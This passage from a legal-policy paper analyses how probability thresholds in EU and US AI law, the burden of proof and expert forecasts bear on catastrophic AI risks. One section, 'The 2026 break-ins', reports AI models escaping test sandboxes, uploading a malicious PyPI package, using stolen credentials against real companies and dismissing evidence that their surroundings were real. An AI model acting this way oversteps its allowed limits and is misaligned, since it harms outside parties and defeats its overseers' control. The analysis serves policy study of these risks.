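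Neither the definition of systemic risk nor these parts of the code contain a special rule for improbable catastrophes. The closest is an introductory clause that recognizes the importance of the precautionary principle when scientific data is too poor for a complete assessment. Like the EU court cases on animal feed, this clause is about weak evidence, and a harm can be improbable even when the evidence is good. Its one practical step is that companies should consider trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. Another introductory clause calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, so a company that measures risk by expected harm might conclude that an unlikely catastrophe needs only a brief look.

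### How much providers decide for themselves

Gasiola and colleagues' main criticism is that a company that controls the assessment method can make its own risk look lower. They make this point about AI systems under the Act's risk levels, but it applies at least as strongly to the code, because there the company chooses how to estimate the risk, defines the tiers and judges its own model against them.

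One reply is that a fixed method would soon be out of date. The code requires companies to use at least state-of-the-art methods, so their obligations can become stricter as the science improves. Gasiola and colleagues also doubt that any single interpretation of probability suits every case.

A stronger reply is that companies have to disclose their risk estimates and the evidence behind them. Before release, a signatory must send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report with its risk estimates and a detailed justification for accepting them. The report must include the results of relevant tests, with at least five random samples from each. After release, the company normally has to give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. These rules make it difficult to hide a convenient estimate, but they don't specify what the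 AI Office should do if it simply disagrees with one.

Much then depends on whether the AI Office can check the reports. The drafters of the code wanted the office's AI safety unit to have 100 staff. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the evaluation unit had 36 when its enforcement powers began. Two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during the summer. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Act through the European Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

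The AI Office has since become more active. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Which duties apply now

The 2026 amendments left the definition of risk and the Article 6(3) exemption as they were but postponed the rules on high-risk systems. As of December 2026, the position is:

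| Rule | Words about likelihood | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Original eight bans | "Reasonably likely" in the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, none in the facial-recognition ban | February 2, 2025 |
| Ban on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material | "Reasonably foreseeable and reproducible", for systems with another purpose | December 2, 2026 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | "Actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
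| High-risk uses in Annex III | Exemption if there is no "significant risk" | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | Depends mainly on existing product-safety law | August 2, 2028 |

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring general-purpose models released before August 2025 into compliance.

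The delay affects catastrophic risks less than other risks, because the rules on general-purpose models are already enforceable. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can request safeguards once an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. This standard sets a minimum for the evidence, but the harm doesn't have to be imminent, as the leaked Anthropic draft would require, or even likely.

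## Whether catastrophic AI harms fall below the law's probability limits

A law with a minimum probability excludes an AI catastrophe only if the catastrophe is less likely than that minimum. Recent forecasts suggest that this is true of some catastrophes but not others. They put the yearly chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage at about 3 or 4 percent, which is probably higher than any minimum a court would read into the laws on frontier models. For an AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, the yearly figure is between about 0.02 and 0.2 percent, so whether the law excludes it depends on which limit a regulator uses. All these figures are people's judgments, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count.

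### What 272 experts expected by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study involved 272 experts from 37 countries and ran between September and November 2025. It covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

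The experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over five years. They did this first assuming that companies and governments would add no new precautions, and then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones. The last column of the table converts the second set of answers into a yearly chance.

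| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, no new precautions | Catastrophe by 2030, practical precautions | Yearly chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 2.3% |
| AI with the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% | 1.9% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% | 1.4% |

Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. With precautions, all 24 still had at least 5 percent, which is about 1 percent a year. Every risk in the study would therefore reach even a 1 percent yearly minimum. (Nobody should add the figures together, because one disaster could belong to several categories.)

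That result matters less because the study's definition of "catastrophe" covers more than mass death. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) put the odds at one in five that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". But the study's severity scale, which MIT FutureTech has published, has ten categories of harm, and a risk counts as catastrophic if it reaches the top level in any of them. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would $100 billion in financial losses, a total surveillance state or the global collapse of democracy. The study doesn't separate these, so an expert who gave 20 points to catastrophe may have been thinking mostly about financial losses.

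The definition also fits American law badly. California's SB 53 counts only deaths, serious injuries and property damage, so a surveillance state is not a catastrophic risk under the law, however likely it is. But SB 53 has a lower threshold for casualties. It applies at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while the study places an event with 51 deaths two levels below catastrophic. The study could therefore overstate the chance of mass death while understating the chance of a harm that meets SB 53's threshold.

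The experts may also have been more worried than most. Some nominated themselves, and they rated the risks they work on. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than good forecasters do.

### Smaller and larger disasters

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs surveys and tournaments on hard-to-predict events, asked a question much closer to the American laws. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent.

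Experts and superforecasters also thought that if such an event happened, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035. Multiplying the two answers gives roughly a one-in-three chance by 2035, or about 4 percent a year. This would satisfy nearly any reading of "foreseeable" or "material". The chance by 2050 would even meet the standard that the gasoline companies proposed in *Ethyl*, which required harm to be at least probable.

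SB 53 might still exclude the event because of its cause, even though its probability is high enough. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. If an AI system misjudged the load on a power grid and 60 people died in the blackout, SB 53 might not apply, because no one would have built a weapon, and the model wouldn't have evaded anyone's control or done anything that would be a crime if a person did it.

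The FRI also asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of the world's population dies within five years. The answers depended on how fast AI improves by 2030:

| AI progress by 2030 | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

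These median expert forecasts come to between 0.02 and 0.04 percent a year with slow progress and between 0.1 and 0.2 percent a year with rapid progress. So far, AI looks closer to the rapid scenario. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes "striking advances" in fields from mathematics to coding in the year after the law passed.

### Epidemics

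Researchers have tried to connect the probability of a biological weapons disaster to what AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

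Most participants thought AI wouldn't reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. By the experts' estimates, the risk was therefore already about 1.5 percent a year, with AI responsible for 1.2 percentage points of it.

But a later experiment suggests that AI models that do well on a virology test may not give much practical help. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from the summer of 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 6.6 percent of the internet-only group finished all three core tasks, compared with 5.2 percent of the group with AI. The difference was not statistically significant.

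Before seeing these results, 77 forecasters and specialists gave a median probability of 0.3 percent to a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Afterwards, the median fell to 0.2 percent. The drop was small for such a disappointing result, but the models in the trial were already out of date. The participants said they would raise their estimate to 0.7 percent if a new trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it.

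A calculation that assumes the minimum of 100,000 deaths per epidemic probably understates the expected harm, perhaps by a factor of 14, because such an epidemic could kill far more people. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that certain AI abilities might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 percent to 1 percent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. If AI changes only how often such epidemics happen, these figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

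Precautions could remove much of the added risk. In the FRI's survey of biology experts, the median estimate of the annual epidemic risk was 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies blocked attempts to get around their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that reduction would save an expected 850 lives a year. If each life is valued at $10 million, the Hand formula would justify spending up to $8.5 billion a year on these precautions.

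### Where forecasters and specialists disagree

Estimates differ most for the worst outcomes. Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers about an event with 50 deaths, though the superforecasters were slightly more worried. For epidemics, the middle half of the answers in the first survey by Parry and colleagues ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold difference. If each epidemic killed 100,000 people, those probabilities would imply between 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year.

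Groups can differ widely in their median estimates of the chance that AI will end humanity or come close to it. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of bringing together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all specialists, gave a median estimate of 20 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12 percent.

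An older survey of AI researchers, from 2023, can't be compared with a yearly limit because its question set no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A 5 percent chance over 50 years is about 0.1 percent a year, but over 1,000 years it's about 0.005 percent a year.

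The laboratory trial gives a little evidence for trusting the superforecasters over the virologists. The median superforecaster predicted that 16 percent of the novices with AI would succeed, while the median virologist predicted 40 percent. Both predictions were too high, the virologists' by much more. But the groups were small, and predicting an eight-week trial is a different skill from predicting a pandemic. The forecasters who did best on the trial had given a median outbreak risk of 0.18 percent beforehand, not far from the whole group's 0.3 percent.

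### Risk to each person

A forecast about an event doesn't directly show how much danger each person is in. For that, a regulator has to multiply:

individual risk = chance of the event × share of the population it kills

The table shows how likely a disaster must be to reach OSHA's benzene benchmark of one death per 1,000 workers over 45 years, assuming the risk is spread evenly over 8 billion people.

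| Deaths | Share of people killed | Chance over 45 years needed to reach the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 80,000 | Impossible with one event (it would take 80) |
| 8 million | 1 in 1,000 | 100% |
| 800 million | 1 in 10 | 1% |
| 8 billion | Everyone | 0.1% |

A single disaster that kills fewer than 8 million people can't reach the benchmark even if it is certain to happen. The 1.5 percent yearly chance of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths amounts to 1,500 expected deaths a year worldwide, more than twice the number that OSHA hoped to prevent with its 1989 limits on 376 substances. Yet each person's risk is about one in 5 million a year, or one in 119,000 over 45 years, which is less than a hundredth of the benchmark.

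As a societal risk, the same epidemic is well above HSE's limit, which is a yearly chance of one in 5,000 for accidents that kill 50 or more people. A yearly chance of 1.5 percent is 75 times that limit, and even the 0.2 percent estimated after the laboratory trial is ten times the limit. An agency could get a higher figure for individual risk by calculating it only for the people most at risk, as the EPA does for cancer, but it would have trouble identifying them before a pandemic.

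Under the individual measure, the largest disasters reach the legal threshold much more easily. The FRI's slow-progress forecast puts the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within 45 years at 1 to 2 percent. Each person's risk of being killed is therefore at least 1 to 2 in 1,000, which reaches the benzene benchmark. With rapid progress, the risk is at least 5 to 10 in 1,000.

If an existential catastrophe kills nearly everyone and is equally likely in every year until 2100, the skeptics' estimate of 0.12 percent gives each person a risk of about 0.7 in 1,000 over 45 years, which is only slightly below OSHA's benchmark. The worried group's estimate of 20 percent gives a risk of about 120 in 1,000, which is far above it.

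### The 2026 break-ins

The surveys all predate a series of incidents that became public in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered Hugging Face's systems.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into real organizations. It later found a fourth. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet.

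In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model then used credentials stolen from that company to get further into its systems. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data.

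At first, Anthropic thought these incidents were mostly operational failures and that the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and acted recklessly to complete their tasks. When Anthropic recreated the conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models were willing to about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during a test. A configuration mistake can't explain that incident, because the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

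None of these incidents was close to a catastrophe, but they make it much easier to foresee part of one, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. SB 53 covers such attacks, which a developer could have called speculative before July. Anthropic admits that its testing before release did not anticipate the incidents, but no developer can use that excuse if a similar one happens again. In Europe, the incidents would also make it harder to dismiss the risk as "purely hypothetical", an objection that EU courts accept against precautionary rules. Ziosi and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

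A court would still have to decide what exactly must be foreseeable. If it is a break-in by an AI model, the question is settled. If it is a break-in that kills more than 50 people, the developer can point to all the steps in between:

P(catastrophe) = P(break-in) × P(catastrophe | break-in)

Suppose someone had estimated a 10 percent chance of such a break-in each year, and a one-in-10,000 chance that it would lead to a catastrophe. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would have been one in 100,000 a year. Now that break-ins have happened repeatedly, the estimated chance of a break-in should be close to 100 percent, which raises the chance of catastrophe to about one in 10,000 a year.

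The second number is still mostly a guess. Five break-ins without a catastrophe can't rule out even a 40 percent chance that the next one causes a catastrophe. The models' behavior during the break-ins is more informative, and some of it is reassuring. According to Anthropic, its models kept to their assigned tasks, didn't work with other models and never tried to hide what they had done. They were also running without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. The break-ins are good evidence that models can recklessly harm outsiders, but much weaker evidence that one would try to take power or kill people.

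SB 53 doesn't require reports of a loss of control that hurts nobody, so California might not have learned of such incidents if the companies hadn't disclosed them.

### Which disasters pass which limits

The table compares the forecasts with three limits: a hypothetical legal minimum of 1 percent a year, HSE's limit of 0.02 percent a year for societal risk, and OSHA's benchmark for individual risk.

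| Disaster | Yearly chance | 1% minimum | HSE's societal limit | OSHA's individual benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event with 50 deaths | Up to 3–4% | Probably above | Probably above | Far below |
| Epidemic with 100,000 deaths, median forecast | 0.2–0.3% | Below | Above | Far below |
| Same epidemic, if AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | Above | Above | Far below |
| More than 10% of humanity dies, slow AI progress | 0.02–0.04% | Below | Near or above | At or above |
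| More than 10% of humanity dies, rapid AI progress | 0.1–0.2% | Below | Above | Above |
| Existential catastrophe, skeptics | 0.002% | Below | Below | Slightly below |
| Existential catastrophe, worried specialists | 0.3% | Below | Above | Far above |

The first row is uncertain because the forecast also counts events that do $100 billion in damage without killing anyone. The epidemic forecasts include outbreaks unrelated to AI, so the relevant probability would be lower under a law that covers only the risk AI adds.

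The 1 percent minimum and OSHA's benchmark give nearly opposite results. The minimum covers the smaller disasters but excludes the ones that could kill a tenth of humanity or more. OSHA's benchmark does the reverse, because it depends on the share of people who die. A legislature that adopted either one for AI would exclude an important class of disasters.

None of these disasters would pass a strict imminence test. Forecasters think the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage is more likely than not by 2050. Its chance is 4 percent a year, but only about 0.5 percent over the 45 days that a provisional order lasts under the FRONTIER Act.

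The tail risks are the disasters that would kill a large part of humanity. An epidemic counts as one only on the lowest estimates, such as 0.005 percent a year. On these forecasts, the tail risks account for most of the expected deaths. A 0.02 percent yearly chance of losing a tenth of humanity amounts to 160,000 expected deaths a year, about a hundred times as many as the 1.5 percent chance of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The skeptics' estimate for an existential catastrophe comes to about 125,000 a year. A minimum probability of 1 percent would exclude both of these catastrophes, but a minimum of one in a million would include them.

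## Who has to prove the risk when its probability is uncertain

When forecasters estimated the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent. A legal threshold of 0.1 percent falls inside that range, so the forecasts don't establish whether the law covers the epidemic. The result then depends on who has the burden of proof, because that side loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

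### One range, three burdens

Suppose a new AI model might cause a disaster that kills 100,000 people, and credible experts put the yearly chance anywhere from 0.01 to 5 percent. If every tenfold step within that range is equally plausible, the mean chance is about 0.8 percent.

A regulator who has to show that the risk exceeds the threshold must persuade someone who believes the lowest estimate, whereas a developer who has to show that the model is safe must persuade someone who believes the highest. A law could instead require both to act on credible evidence, without waiting for either to prove its case. The mean estimate is a reasonable figure to use for that rule.

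| Legal threshold, per year | Regulator must show the risk (0.01%) | Credible evidence is enough (0.8%) | Developer must show safety (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No restriction | No restriction | No restriction |
| 1% | No restriction | No restriction | Restriction |
| 0.1% | No restriction | Restriction | Restriction |
| 0.02% | No restriction | Restriction | Restriction |
| 0.001% | Restriction | Restriction | Restriction |

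The result for this model is the same at any threshold between 0.02 and 5 percent, as long as the burden of proof stays with the same party. Legislators who lowered the threshold from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would therefore not change the result. Moving the burden between the regulator and the developer reverses it at every threshold in that range.

The mean is easy to dispute because it depends on which steps in probability are assumed to be equally plausible. If every percentage point is equally plausible, instead of every tenfold step, the mean rises to about 2.5 percent and the model exceeds a 1 percent threshold.

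The table also assumes a demanding standard of proof. Civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not. If each tenfold step gets equal weight, the true probability has a 26 percent chance of being above 1 percent, so the developer would win whichever side had the burden of proof. But that calculation needs an agreed weighting, which experts can't supply under deep uncertainty. A judge who finds no weighting convincing has to rule against the side with the burden.

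The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about the risk. A developer whose model is legal until someone proves it dangerous has little reason to look for dangers. This adds to the incentives for risk hacking under the EU's AI Act. The developer also holds most of the evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites earlier work on "information capture", in which companies gain control of a regulator's decisions by submitting large volumes of technically complex material. Making the developer prove safety wouldn't solve this problem, because someone would still have to check thousands of pages.

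In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point to tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when calls for better evidence helped delay regulation and protect industry. They want regulation to begin with finding and studying the risks.

Requiring proof of safety has the opposite problem. If nobody can lower the highest risk estimate from 5 percent, the model stays off the market even when the true risk is 0.01 percent.

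How much the burden of proof matters depends on the measure the government is considering. At $10 million a life, the expected loss is $100 million a year on the lowest estimate, $8 billion on the mean and $50 billion on the highest. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year and halves the risk is worth buying on all three estimates. Withdrawing the model, at a cost of $20 billion a year, is worthwhile only on the highest estimate. A legislature could therefore require cheap safeguards when there is credible evidence of a risk, and make the regulator prove more before it withdraws a model.

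### Whether AI probabilities are usable

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't use such ranges for existential risk at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider the ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a skeptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, known as a reference class. Car insurers use accidents among similar drivers. For human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn anything from either about losing control of a superintelligent machine.

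Another way to estimate the probability is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers can do this for large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates size to frequency. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI progress and how governments will respond to it.

The remaining way to estimate the probability is personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median estimate among superforecasters was 0.38 percent.

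A forecaster's track record normally helps to show whether to trust them, but it hardly helps with tail risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never gives a probability below 1 percent and so could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Showing reliably that the first is better would take around 100 million forecasts with a common scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

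Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from political legitimacy that a government that restricts people's freedom should be able to justify the restriction to reasonable people who disagree. On this view, those who want to restrict AI have to justify their probability estimates, which puts the burden of proof on the regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor still support policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

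The usual reply is that declining to estimate is itself a choice. A regulator who leaves a model on the market because nobody can estimate its risk treats it the same as a model whose risk is below the threshold. Calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, though a vague one. A reader who commented on the essay added that the same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, because there is no reference class for that either.

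Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also much stronger for extinction than for smaller disasters. Epidemics, cyberattacks and blackouts have happened before, and the 2026 break-ins are real cases of AI models attacking outsiders. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the difference is one of degree, and they support forecasting AI's progress on specific tasks. They make a good case that a survey median shouldn't be enough to justify a costly restriction, but the lack of a reliable probability estimate isn't evidence that a model is safe.

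Lohn (2026) suggests in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that part of the disagreement comes from asking experts for only one number. For example, suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank. At least one side in six has a star, but as many as four in six could. If you guess from the sides you have seen, you would put the probability of rolling a star at one in three.

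Lohn divides an expert's view of a catastrophe into evidence for it (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

probability = C ÷ (C + N)

Two experts can then give the same probability for very different reasons:

| Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
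| 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

The expert in the bottom row would be little help to whichever side has the burden of proof, because a regulator could show very little evidence of danger and a developer could rule out almost none of the danger.

These numbers are still guesses, as Lohn admits, and they aren't always lower and upper limits on the probability. They also depend on the rule used to combine experts' estimates. Suppose one expert assigns 15 percent to catastrophe and 85 percent to no catastrophe, while another assigns 20 percent and 80 percent. One standard rule gives 4.2 percent for both Belief and Plausibility. Another treats the experts' disagreement as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3 percent and a Plausibility of 32 percent.

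### Probabilistic risk assessment, step by step

Probabilistic risk assessment breaks a possible disaster into parts that people can estimate separately. It became prominent in the Apollo space program and later spread to nuclear power and chemical plants. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a version for general-purpose AI, with a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. It works roughly like this:

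1. List the hazards by going through the model's abilities, its specialist knowledge and what it has access to.
2. Trace how each hazard could lead to harm, working forward from the model and backward from the harm.
3. Break complicated scenarios into smaller parts and place their likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten.
4. Record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.
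5. Combine the results into a report card that officials or managers can use alongside other evidence.

An invented example shows where a range of 0.01 to 5 percent might come from:

| Step toward a biological attack | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Someone makes a serious attempt during the year | 10% | 50% |
| The model gets them past the main technical obstacle | 1% | 20% |
| The attempt then causes a disaster | 10% | 50% |
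| All three happen | 0.01% | 5% |

The mean depends on whether the three estimates are correlated. With equal weight again on each tenfold step, the mean is about 0.4 percent if the estimates are independent. It doubles to about 0.8 percent if whatever makes one estimate high also makes the others high, such as attackers being more capable than people think. Touzet and colleagues find that published work on AI risk tends to overlook such connections.

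The breakdown also shows that the model's contribution is the step to test, because it is the most uncertain, with a 20-fold range. If a trial with novices narrowed it to between 1 and 3 percent, the highest total would fall from 5 to 0.75 percent. A developer who had to show that the risk was below 1 percent would then succeed, so it would have a good reason to pay for the trial. If the regulator had the burden of proof, the model would have been legal without the trial, and the developer would have gained nothing from running it.

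Trials of these methods have so far produced partial results. Anterola and colleagues lacked real inputs for their calculations, and Active Site's laboratory trial measured only one step, how much AI helps novices. According to Touzet and colleagues, most public estimates measure only what a model can do. A risk estimate also needs to account for who would misuse the model and what would happen next.

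AI is also harder to assess than a power grid, where engineers can combine the known failure rates of generators and transformers. As Wisakanto and colleagues explain, nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not finding one doesn't prove the model lacks it. The upper estimate, which a developer would have to lower to prove safety, is therefore the hardest to establish.

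Touzet and colleagues describe one arrangement in which developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the results, and regulators would compare them with limits set in advance. The law would still have to specify whose estimate to use if the developer and the auditor disagree by a factor of 100. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks, so neither side could simply appeal to accepted practice.

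### Pricing AI disasters like terrorism

Insurers already estimate losses from events that have never happened. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a program that shares extreme terrorism losses between insurers and the government. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the government to copy part of that program for AI.

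Each year the Treasury Department writes a detailed attack scenario and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Insurers estimate the property damage, business losses and disability claims, and work out how much they and the government would each pay. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90 percent respond. The estimated cost of one scenario, an attack on nuclear plants that releases radioactive material, was more than $240 billion.

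The program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues expect an AI version to reveal weaknesses that governments could fix in advance, and they think calculating losses would calm exaggerated fears. They admit that an AI disaster could be global and trigger other disasters, which would make it much harder to price than a bomb in one city.

The exercise estimates how bad a given disaster would be, but not how likely it is. If an AI disaster would also cost $240 billion, a yearly chance of 0.01 to 5 percent gives an expected annual loss of $24 million to $12 billion. A better damage estimate would not narrow that range. It would be more useful for the first step of a severity-first test.

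To estimate the probability of a loss, insurers need records of how often things go wrong. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modeled on aviation's reporting system, because data on the frequency and size of losses is missing. Such a database would help most with common failures, but it could at least record the near-catastrophes that SB 53 mostly leaves out.

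### What a federal court would decide

Suppose Congress lets the Commerce Department restrict models that pose a "foreseeable and material risk" of catastrophe. The department restricts a model whose risk of causing one is between 0.01 and 5 percent, and the developer sues.

The meaning of "material" is a legal question, and since *Loper Bright* (2024) judges have had to answer such questions for themselves. If they decide that it means at least 1 percent, the department can't win by preferring a lower figure.

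Whether this model meets the standard is a question of fact and scientific judgment, and federal courts still give agencies considerable room on such questions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court held that judges should generally be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. In that case, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had assumed that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful. The same deference would protect the Commerce Department if it dismissed a catastrophic risk, as long as it explained why.

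*Loper Bright* also accepts that Congress can authorize an agency to define a term, or use a flexible word such as "reasonable". Judges then check whether the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. A law that told Commerce to define "material risk" would therefore be safer for the department than one that left the phrase unexplained.

A developer might also argue that such a vague standard unconstitutionally hands Congress's power to an agency. That argument became harder to make after *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The challengers objected that Congress had let the Federal Communications Commission raise money for telephone and internet subsidies without capping the amount. The Supreme Court upheld the program six to three, holding that Congress had to provide a general policy and limits on the agency's authority, but that the limits didn't have to be numerical.

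An AI law probably doesn't need a numerical probability either, especially if it lists the harms it covers and sets a minimum death toll. But the Court repeated that Congress must give more guidance when it grants broader powers, so a law that let an official stop any AI model for any "unacceptable" risk would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge.

A court could still read in a requirement to show significant risk, as the plurality did in the benzene case. Justice Stevens did so partly to avoid a constitutional problem with an almost unlimited power, and *Consumers' Research* makes that problem less pressing. He also relied on the wording of a workplace safety law, whereas here judges already have the phrase "foreseeable and material" to interpret. Judges who dislike giving one department so much control over AI could read "material" strictly.

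The benzene approach is more likely to return if an agency uses an old, general law to regulate AI. Under the major questions doctrine, judges expect clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic and political importance. Under the benzene approach, the agency would have to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, which would be difficult.

These rulings concern federal agencies. California's courts would apply state law to SB 53. Congress could change the federal rule by writing the burden of proof into the statute. The leaked Anthropic draft would do this by requiring the Commerce Department to persuade a judge who owes it no deference.

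### Federal cost-benefit guidance

A federal agency writing a major AI rule would also have to compare the rule's costs and benefits under Circular A-4, guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB published a new version in November 2023. President Trump revoked the order that had led to that version, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* recounts, and in January 2025 told OMB to bring back the 2003 version.

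The 2003 circular has no special rule for catastrophes. It recommends expected values over worst-case estimates. As Resources for the Future's *Not a Sure Thing* describes, it also requires a formal analysis of uncertainty for rules with annual costs or benefits above $1 billion. If the science is too uncertain to assign probabilities, an agency can present several plausible scenarios instead. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls OMB's guidance vague and unquantifiable probabilities a major blind spot of cost-benefit analysis.

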